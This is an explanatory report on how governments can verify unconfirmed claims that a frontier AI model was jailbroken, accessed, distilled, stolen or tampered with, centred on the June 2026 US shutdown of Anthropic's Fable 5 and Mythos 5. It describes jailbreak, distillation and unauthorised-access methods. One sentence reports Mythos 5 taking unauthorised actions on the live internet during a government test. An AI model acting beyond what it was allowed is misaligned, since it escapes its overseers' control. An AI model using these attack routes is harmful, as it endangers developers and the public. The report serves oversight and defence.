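# How governments should act on uncorroborated reports that a frontier AI model was compromised

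## What is a compromised model, and when is a report of one uncorroborated?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In mid-2026, these included Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The skills that make these models useful to programmers can also help someone break into computer systems, so governments have begun to treat loss of control over a model as a security matter. They sometimes hear of such a loss before anyone can confirm it. In June 2026, the US government acted on a report that testers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic took two models offline for all users.

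Most people who use a frontier model never hold a copy of it. They type into an app or connect their own software, and the developer's servers run the model and send back an answer. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and its developer can watch for misuse, close an account, add a filter or turn the whole model off. The model itself consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers. But anyone who did copy them could run the model on other machines, where the developer could not turn it off. Whether a government can end a danger by ordering a model offline therefore depends largely on whether someone has copied the weights.

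### Five kinds of compromise

A compromise is any loss of control over who can use a model, what people can make it do, or who holds a copy. At least five kinds of event fit that description, and they call for different responses.

The most common kind of compromise is probably the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and produces answers the developer meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes a minor kind, which works only on requests that the company blocks as a precaution although they are probably harmless. Turning off the hosted model ends the danger from that model, but the attacker keeps any answers already obtained and can try the same technique on a competitor's model. A government learns little from a report that merely says a model was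 jailbroken, because skilled people find jailbreaks so often. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Unauthorised access means that someone with a stolen password or a false identity uses the hosted model as a customer would, without needing any trick with prompts. This matters most where a developer has reserved a version for a few people. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cyber-security work. An intruder in one of their accounts would have had much less to get around. The developer can shut an intruder out by switching off the model or, if it can find the account, by closing it without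 affecting other users.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers so that it imitates the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a compromise when an outsider does it on a large scale against the developer's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. In this case, unauthorised access was a means of distillation. Switching off the hosted model stops further collection but not the imitation, which already runs on someone else's servers. It is less clear how good the imitation is and how long it stays good. The White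 House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Theft of the weights gives the attacker the model itself, without the cost of training it. Researchers at the policy institute RAND (2024) put the reported cost of training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, at $78 million, and the cost of running a model of that kind at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Apart from computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, and might be able to work that out from the weights. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, and the thief can also remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that bad actors can disable the safeguards of models with public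 weights by retraining them on harmful examples. Switching off the hosted model does not affect the stolen copy, and may make matters worse for a while if people defending computer systems lose access to the model while the thief keeps it. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

In a tampering attack, the attacker changes the weights or the training data so that the developer's own model misbehaves for its ordinary users. SecurityWeek gives the example of an intruder who alters a factory's model to disrupt production, without stealing it. Turning off a hosted model protects its users at once, provided that no altered copies run elsewhere. Turning it back on is harder, because the developer needs a version it knows is clean. If the attacker altered the training data, the developer may not have a clean version until it trains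 a new one.

### Did it happen, who did it, and how much harm does it allow?

A report that names the kind of compromise still combines three claims. "Chinese hackers have stolen a dangerous model" combines the claims that a model was stolen, that Chinese hackers stole it, and that it is dangerous. The evidence for each may be of very different quality.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has been compromised. A tester who demonstrates a jailbreak has confirmed that the safeguards can fail, but not that anyone hostile has found the same technique. A system that looks clean is weak evidence against theft, because a capable intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek points out. But RAND observes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice than the theft of a short document. A developer's statement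 that it has seen no sign of theft is therefore some evidence that none occurred, though its strength depends on whether the developer was monitoring the traffic out of its storage.

A compromise is often reported before the attacker is identified. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an AI safety newsletter, recounts that OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models had carried out the attack. This was an attack by models rather than a compromise of the kinds above, but it followed the same order. Anyone who blamed a hostile state in the meantime was wrong about the attacker, even though the attack was real. That mistake would not matter for some measures, such as a developer fixing the vulnerability, but a government that imposes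 sanctions has to identify the attacker correctly.

The US accusations about distillation, for example, were firmer on some points than on others. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024. The agencies stated this without qualification but said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's embassy had already dismissed a similar White House memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

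An uncorroborated report is one that no independent source or test has yet confirmed. The evidence of distillation grew stronger over time. Just Security traces it back to 2024, when security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. By early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made accusations, and Google had documented similar attempts against its model Gemini. Each developer can see the traffic to its own models, so these count as separate observations, but none of the three is disinterested, because they all compete with the firms they accuse. Their agreement is better evidence that large-scale extraction took place than of what Beijing knew, which no developer's logs would show.

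How much harm a compromise allows is the question on which people with the same facts can still disagree. In June 2026 both sides accepted that a tester had found a jailbreak, and yet, as Rozenshtein reports, the former White House AI czar David Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" while Anthropic called it narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. There was no agreed scale on which an outsider could place the two descriptions. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

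- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do;
- how many distinct offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can obtain the technique.

These questions seem sensible. But under the first, any jailbreak scores low if a weaker public model could match its results, which was also Anthropic's main defence in June. A government might reasonably want someone other than a developer to set the scale and do the scoring.

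Stolen weights lose much of their advantage over existing tools as models with public weights catch up. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that models with public weights trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. On that estimate, much of what a thief gains over everyone else is a head start of some months, though that could still be long enough to do a great deal of damage.

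### How intelligence services grade reports

Intelligence services have dealt with unconfirmed reports for much longer than AI developers have, and two of their habits are worth borrowing. One is to grade the source and the information separately. British naval intelligence devised a system for this during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it under the name of the Admiralty code. Each report gets a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Admiralty Scale* lists the letters as A (completely reliable), B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable), D (not usually reliable) and E (unreliable), and the numbers as 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful) and 5 (improbable). F and 6 are outside the ranking and mean that the grader cannot judge. A source with no track record gets an F, even if the story is plausible.

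The letter rates the source's track record. The number rates the particular claim, and however trustworthy the source is, a claim gets a 1 only if someone else confirms it. SANS, a cyber-security training organisation, says the two grades are kept separate to guard against bias. But graders tend to give matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source still affects how they rate the claim. When researchers showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts only the grades, the analysts rated an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5) as more trustworthy than a confirmed claim from an unreliable one (E1). Words such as "trustworthy" and "credible" draw attention to the source, and when the researchers asked instead which claim was more likely to be accurate, the analysts reversed the order.

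The other habit is to state how probable a judgment is, and to say separately how good the basis for it is. The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), to give the directive its title, analysts who express a likelihood must pick from a fixed set of terms:

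| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how much evidence supports a judgment and how good that evidence is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. They must also describe the quality of their sources, distinguish what they know from what they infer, and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds.

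In practice, agencies apply the confidence levels inconsistently because ICD 203 doesn't define them, according to a study from the National Intelligence University. The two scales also aren't fully independent, since a 99% probability leaves hardly any room for low confidence. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the framework. This makes the "likely" in the September 2026 advisory hard to interpret. If it has its ICD 203 meaning, the agencies allowed a 20 to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. But the directive binds intelligence agencies, and CISA, which co-signed the advisory, is not one of them, so the word may have only its everyday meaning.

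### A credible source with an unconfirmed claim

Suppose a cyber-security company tells a government agency that a foreign group has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The company has been sending the agency warnings for years, and they have usually been right. An official writes that a highly credible source has reported a theft. Two emails later, this has become "credible reporting of a theft", and a minister could reasonably but wrongly think that somebody has checked the claim.

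The company saw two terabytes of data leave the developer's storage overnight for a rented server abroad. The claim that the files were weights is an inference, since backups are large too. The claim that a particular group took them is a weaker inference, based on the group having rented the same server last year. The company doesn't know which model the files might belong to, so it can't assess the harm.

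The company's record earns it a B. Its claim needs a grade of its own, and here the record can mislead. Say that out of every 1,000 large unexplained transfers, 10 are thefts. The company spots 9 of those 10, and it wrongly raises the alarm over 50 of the 990 harmless ones. It has then judged 949 transfers out of 1,000 correctly, which is a record any agency would value. It has also raised 59 alarms, of which 9 were real:

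$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9}{9 + 50} \approx 15\%$$

Real thefts are so rare in this example that even a careful observer's alarms are mostly false. On these numbers, the report is a B4, a doubtful claim from a usually reliable source. An analyst following ICD 203 would write that a theft is very unlikely, then state in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one company's traffic records and a guess about how often such transfers are innocent. A 15% chance that a frontier model was stolen may still justify acting that weekend, but the minister would knowingly be acting on a risk.

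By Sunday two newspapers and an allied government are repeating the warning. If they all got it from the company, its grade is still B4. The developer's record of which files left its storage on Thursday night could raise or lower that grade.

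## What happened when the United States acted on such reports in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that evening, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Press accounts trace the order to two reports. The first was that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic both accept that this happened, but they disagree about how much it mattered. The second was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has published evidence for that report.

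### From release to return

Anthropic had treated Mythos as dangerous from the start. When it introduced the first version in April 2026, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, who use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the programme began with 12 American companies and soon took in about 40 more. Anthropic then proposed another 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. The Washington Post reported that the company later told officials it had added about 50 others.

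On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to S&P Global (2026), it set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials told Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

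On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Jassy mentioned it to officials almost by chance, during a call about something else. He added that other companies' models worried him too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Politico instead reported that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model.

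Officials and Anthropic spoke several times on Friday 12 June. Quartz (2026) reported that Trump personally authorised the restriction. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

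Talks began that weekend, and Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington. By 16 June the two sides were at an impasse, and both models were still off on the evening of 18 June, when Herrera and Nolan published their account. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his new letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

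The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have Mythos 5.

### Why an order about foreign nationals switched the models off for everyone

Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not tell Anthropic to turn anything off. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model, but US export rules count more things as exports than a reader might expect. The law firm Steptoe explains the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A French engineer using Fable 5 on a visit to Boston would have needed a licence as much as one in Paris. (Lawyers dispute whether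 export law covers remote use of a model at all.)

Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every user in the United States, and it says it had no reliable way to do that in real time. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties.

A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests that Anthropic went no further than the government wanted. In that account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended a complete withdrawal and used the rule about nationality to get one.

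Mythos 5 was easier to bring back because Anthropic knew its customers by name. The letter of 26 June covered the approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, so nobody had to check anyone's nationality. That would not have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use.

### Amazon's report of a jailbreak

Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. Most of what the public knows about its report comes from Anthropic or from people Anthropic showed it to.

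Anthropic first described the technique on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Defenders also write such code to prove that a flaw is real, but it is closer to what an attacker needs than a list of flaws is.

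Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. On 14 June more than 80 cyber-security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, arguing that other leading models had the same weakness.

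Officials described something much worse. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Those calls would be strong corroboration if each company had broken Fable 5's safeguards in its own tests, but would add nothing if the five had only heard about Amazon's result. Neither outlet named the five, and Anthropic believed the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

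According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to audit Amazon's findings, and acted after the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models for the Commerce Department. So by the time Lutnick sent his letter, the government had probably corroborated at least the claim that the jailbreak worked.

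It is unclear how dangerous the reported compromise was. Only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter, which left little time for testing, and officials have not said publicly what the NSA tried or what it got the model to do. The NSA was also not neutral. According to the Washington Post, it had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. However, Gizmodo points out that the Post's story relied on anonymous sources and that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

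The two sides disagree partly because they are measuring different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That claim is about what the model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic was describing the output Amazon obtained by getting past the safeguards, and said weaker models could match it. Both claims could be true. Deciding between the two sides would require knowing whether the same technique, pushed further, would have brought out more of what Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and the government has published no result that contradicts this.

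### The suspicion about China

It is harder to say what the second report even claimed, because news organisations worded it in ways that don't match.

Semafor's report, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti added that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it had got access or how the White House had found out. The wording does not necessarily imply a break-in, though many readers probably pictured one.

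In Fortune the next day, Nolan summarised Semafor as reporting that a Chinese-linked group "had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered". Albergotti's Semafor article, as updated on the evening of 13 June, does not connect the group with the jailbreak. Such a connection would have been far more alarming, because it would have meant that a hostile group already had Amazon's jailbreak and that the two reports were about the same jailbreak.

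The White House gave Axios a different account, one that involved no break-in. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, the White House complained that Anthropic itself had let a foreign entity directly linked to China's ruling Communist Party use Mythos. Officials said they had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before Amazon's warning.

| Outlet | Who is said to have had access | How | Source given |
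|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | A China-linked group | Unclear | One person familiar with the matter |
| Fortune | A Chinese-linked group | By using Amazon's jailbreak | Semafor |
| Axios | A foreign entity tied to the Communist Party | Anthropic made Mythos available to it | The White House |

WIRED later identified the entity as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom had made its access public on 4 June, when it announced that it had joined Project Glasswing, as Yoon reported in Edaily. The White House told Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did so days before the export order, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. These dates suggest that SK Telecom may never have had Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, and was using an earlier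 version.

SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking it to China. It belongs to SK Group, which has large business interests there and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. This commercial history might be a reason to look harder at a customer, but it isn't evidence that anyone in China used Mythos.

The White House has not said whether Semafor's "group" is the same as the "entity" the White House described to Axios. They probably are the same, since both stories involve access to Mythos and a link with China during the same few weeks. If so, the second report was more about a disagreement over Anthropic's vetting of a customer than about a compromise, and Anthropic had already ended that customer's access when the order came.

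An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. This does not rule out an earlier conversation, and a source close to the company told Axios that the two had discussed a global telecom company earlier. The source said Anthropic had revoked the access without any threat of export controls. The White House says it did make the threat, and neither side has produced a record.

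Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. Reuters saw a copy and reported, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (carried by the Miami Herald), that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Reuters did not report any allegation in the letter that this had already happened. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, he again referred to "diversion risks".

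No public evidence has since confirmed or refuted the suspicion. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reviewed the claim in July and found that it rested mainly on old or minor business ties. A forecasting site is a weak authority on counter-intelligence, but no official has offered anything stronger.

People sometimes confuse the June events with a separate incident in April, when a private online group reportedly got into an early version of Mythos through a contractor's system. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of activity beyond that system. An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum had got access, China must already have done so. This was a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one, about the April incident.

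### The two accounts of 12 June

The administration and Anthropic also disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Most officials who described that day did so anonymously. The main exception is David Sacks, who still advised Trump and gave his version on X the next day. People close to Anthropic spoke to Axios, Fortune and Fox Business.

| | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
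|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic failed to honour the executive order | The government knew the release date and approved it |
| First contact on 12 June | Officials spent hours, from early Friday, asking the company to withdraw the model | Officials called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes |
| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take the models down, with no details of the threat |
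| Anthropic's answer | It refused, and said the jailbreak was not serious | It argued that the jailbreak was minor, but never refused to fix it |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Some of these claims are more compatible than either side suggests. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Officials could have let it pass and kept trying to persuade Amodei. Politico reported that he took part in three calls with officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Senior officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort. The accounts do conflict about Friday morning, since a first call at 1 pm rules out hours of talks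 early that day, but phone records would settle the question.

Anthropic's complaint that it had no details is fair about the letter, if the company describes it correctly, and perhaps about the first call, but not about the whole day. Amazon had already notified the company of the jailbreak, by Fortune's account, and Amodei argued with officials about how narrow it was. In its statement that night, Anthropic described the technique and said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It still lacked the government's reasons for thinking the jailbreak dangerous, and had received only "verbal evidence" from officials.

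The administration's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem is also weaker than it sounds. Sacks says that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. But the eventual fix involved training a new safety filter, and the government did not lift the controls until more than two weeks later. Anthropic could hardly have trained the filter in 90 minutes, so in practice officials were asking it to withdraw the model that afternoon. It did so only when the letter forced it to. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access", which suggests that a prompt promise to start work might have been enough. The two sides dispute whether the company offered one.

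Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and would rather investors saw the order as arbitrary than the release as careless. The administration had been in conflict with the company for months. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Sacks denied that the conflict had influenced the order.

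Officials gave different reasons for the order, and these implied different conditions for lifting it, which doesn't help the government's case. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. But on the night of the shutdown, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by changing Fable 5's safeguards. The models came back after Anthropic changed the safeguards and the heads of several agencies approved the changes. Officials did not say whether the hardening was finished.

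### What later tests found

Nearly all the published test results come from Anthropic. On 30 June it reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's report described Fable 5 finding, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese firm Moonshot. For the single exploit, all eight models it tested produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that nobody had suggested banning.

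If these results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker only what was already available, and a Chinese user could have got the same from a Chinese model. The results are the best evidence that the order was an overreaction, but they come from a developer testing its own product. The tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they can't show what Fable 5 would have done with the same prompts and a harder target.

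Anthropic says its new safety filter, which it calls a classifier, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. When a request does get through, Anthropic says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block a new one. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic maintains that the behaviour it blocked was routine defensive work, so by its own account the fix disrupts users' work but prevented little harm.

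The public has only second-hand accounts of CAISI's opinion, and they differ. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that when Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show that they had solved the problem, CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and asked for more. Both accounts could be true, since the agencies may have rejected an early patch and accepted a later one, and strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing. But if its own testers at CAISI did think that highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had at release, the government withdrew the model over one gap in them. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results.

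## How can a government check a report, and how fast?

How fast a government can check a report depends mostly on the kind of compromise and on whether the people who hold the evidence will share it. In June 2026, the US government took about a day to act on Amazon's report of a jailbreak. A day is long enough to test whether a jailbreak works, but properly searching a developer's logs takes longer, and it may never be possible to establish that nobody has stolen a model's weights. The times below are rough estimates that assume the developer cooperates.

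| Alleged compromise | What would confirm it | What would count against it | Who holds the evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Testers get the same result, and weaker models can't match it | Many failures with the exact prompts, or weaker models that match the result | Whoever found it, the developer, government testers | Hours to repeat, days to compare |
| Unauthorised access | Logins by the wrong person, or a live demonstration | Complete logs with no such logins | The developer, its contractors and customers | Days to weeks |
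| Distillation | Mass querying from linked accounts, and an imitation that shares the original's quirks | A suspected imitation no closer to the original than other models are | The developer, and anyone who can use the imitation | Weeks |
| Theft of weights | A copy turns up, or records show the files leaving | Complete network records with no unexplained transfer | The developer, cloud companies, intelligence services | Hours to spot an obvious transfer, perhaps never to rule out a theft |
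| Tampering | The running weights differ from a clean copy | The weights match, and the training data is clean | The developer | Hours for the weights, months for the data |

### Repeating a jailbreak

To check a jailbreak, testers need the exact prompts, the model version and a list of any tools connected to the model. They have to run the prompts many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a technique works on one try in ten, five tries will all fail about 59% of the time, so an agency learns very little from five failures. Twenty tries will all fail about 12% of the time, and it takes 44 tries to bring that below 1%.

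Testers also have to check that the answers came from the model named in the report. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got past its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, which may have produced some of the answers. Anthropic also argued that coaxing a model to continue after it refuses is not a true jailbreak unless the user also gets past the separate filters that guard against the worst misuse. Someone with a looser definition could fairly say that Pliny had succeeded.

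The next step is to find out whether the jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. Testers can run the same task on weaker models, as Anthropic did for Amazon's report, and try the technique on harder tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on other developers' models and then judge its severity.

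Government testers can work quickly. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, found ways past the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 within hours. Extending the Fable 5 technique to long, multi-step work took days. Repeating an already documented technique should be faster.

Testers can check a report faster if they already know the model. The NSA and CAISI reportedly had access to Mythos by April, and Anthropic says that the US government and AISI took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. AISI also tests models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which gives an idea of the worst that a complete bypass could expose. Testers who have done this need only find out how much of that a reported jailbreak exposes. But such tests carry risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an AISI test in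 which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it. An agency checking a report in a hurry should probably keep the model off the internet.

On 30 June, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside official testers, and report significant jailbreaks quickly, though it set no deadline for reporting them.

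Getting the prompts can be harder than running them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but make them sign agreements not to disclose the results elsewhere without consent. A researcher who has signed such an agreement may not be free to give a government the prompts, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an exception for governments. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require an agreement of this kind. Officials also can't assume that a developer has looked at a report just because someone sent it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

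### Access logs and the April 2026 Mythos case

Normally only the developer and its contractors can see who is using a hosted model, but in April 2026 journalists revealed unauthorised access to one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, since Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

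Screenshots are easy to fake. A live demonstration is much better evidence, though the group could still pass off another model as Mythos. An official watching the demonstration could rule that out by asking the group to type a nonsense phrase and asking Anthropic to search its logs for it. A match would confirm that the group had access and identify the account it used.

The group seems to have needed little technical skill. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to find the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's web address from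 the way Anthropic names such addresses. Both articles retell Bloomberg's reporting, so neither independently confirms it.

The demonstration could not show what the group had done with Mythos in the previous two weeks. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cyber-security tasks, and only the logs could confirm that.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry. The trade site VKTR noted in April that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. The only later information comes from AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), which briefly summarises a June article in The Verge and says the group had access for two weeks before being cut off. Two weeks from 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published its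 story, so Anthropic may have ended the access as soon as it heard. However, on 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still repeated Bloomberg's report that the access was continuing. The public therefore has good evidence that the access happened but thin evidence that it ended, and the claim that it did no harm rests only on an anonymous source.

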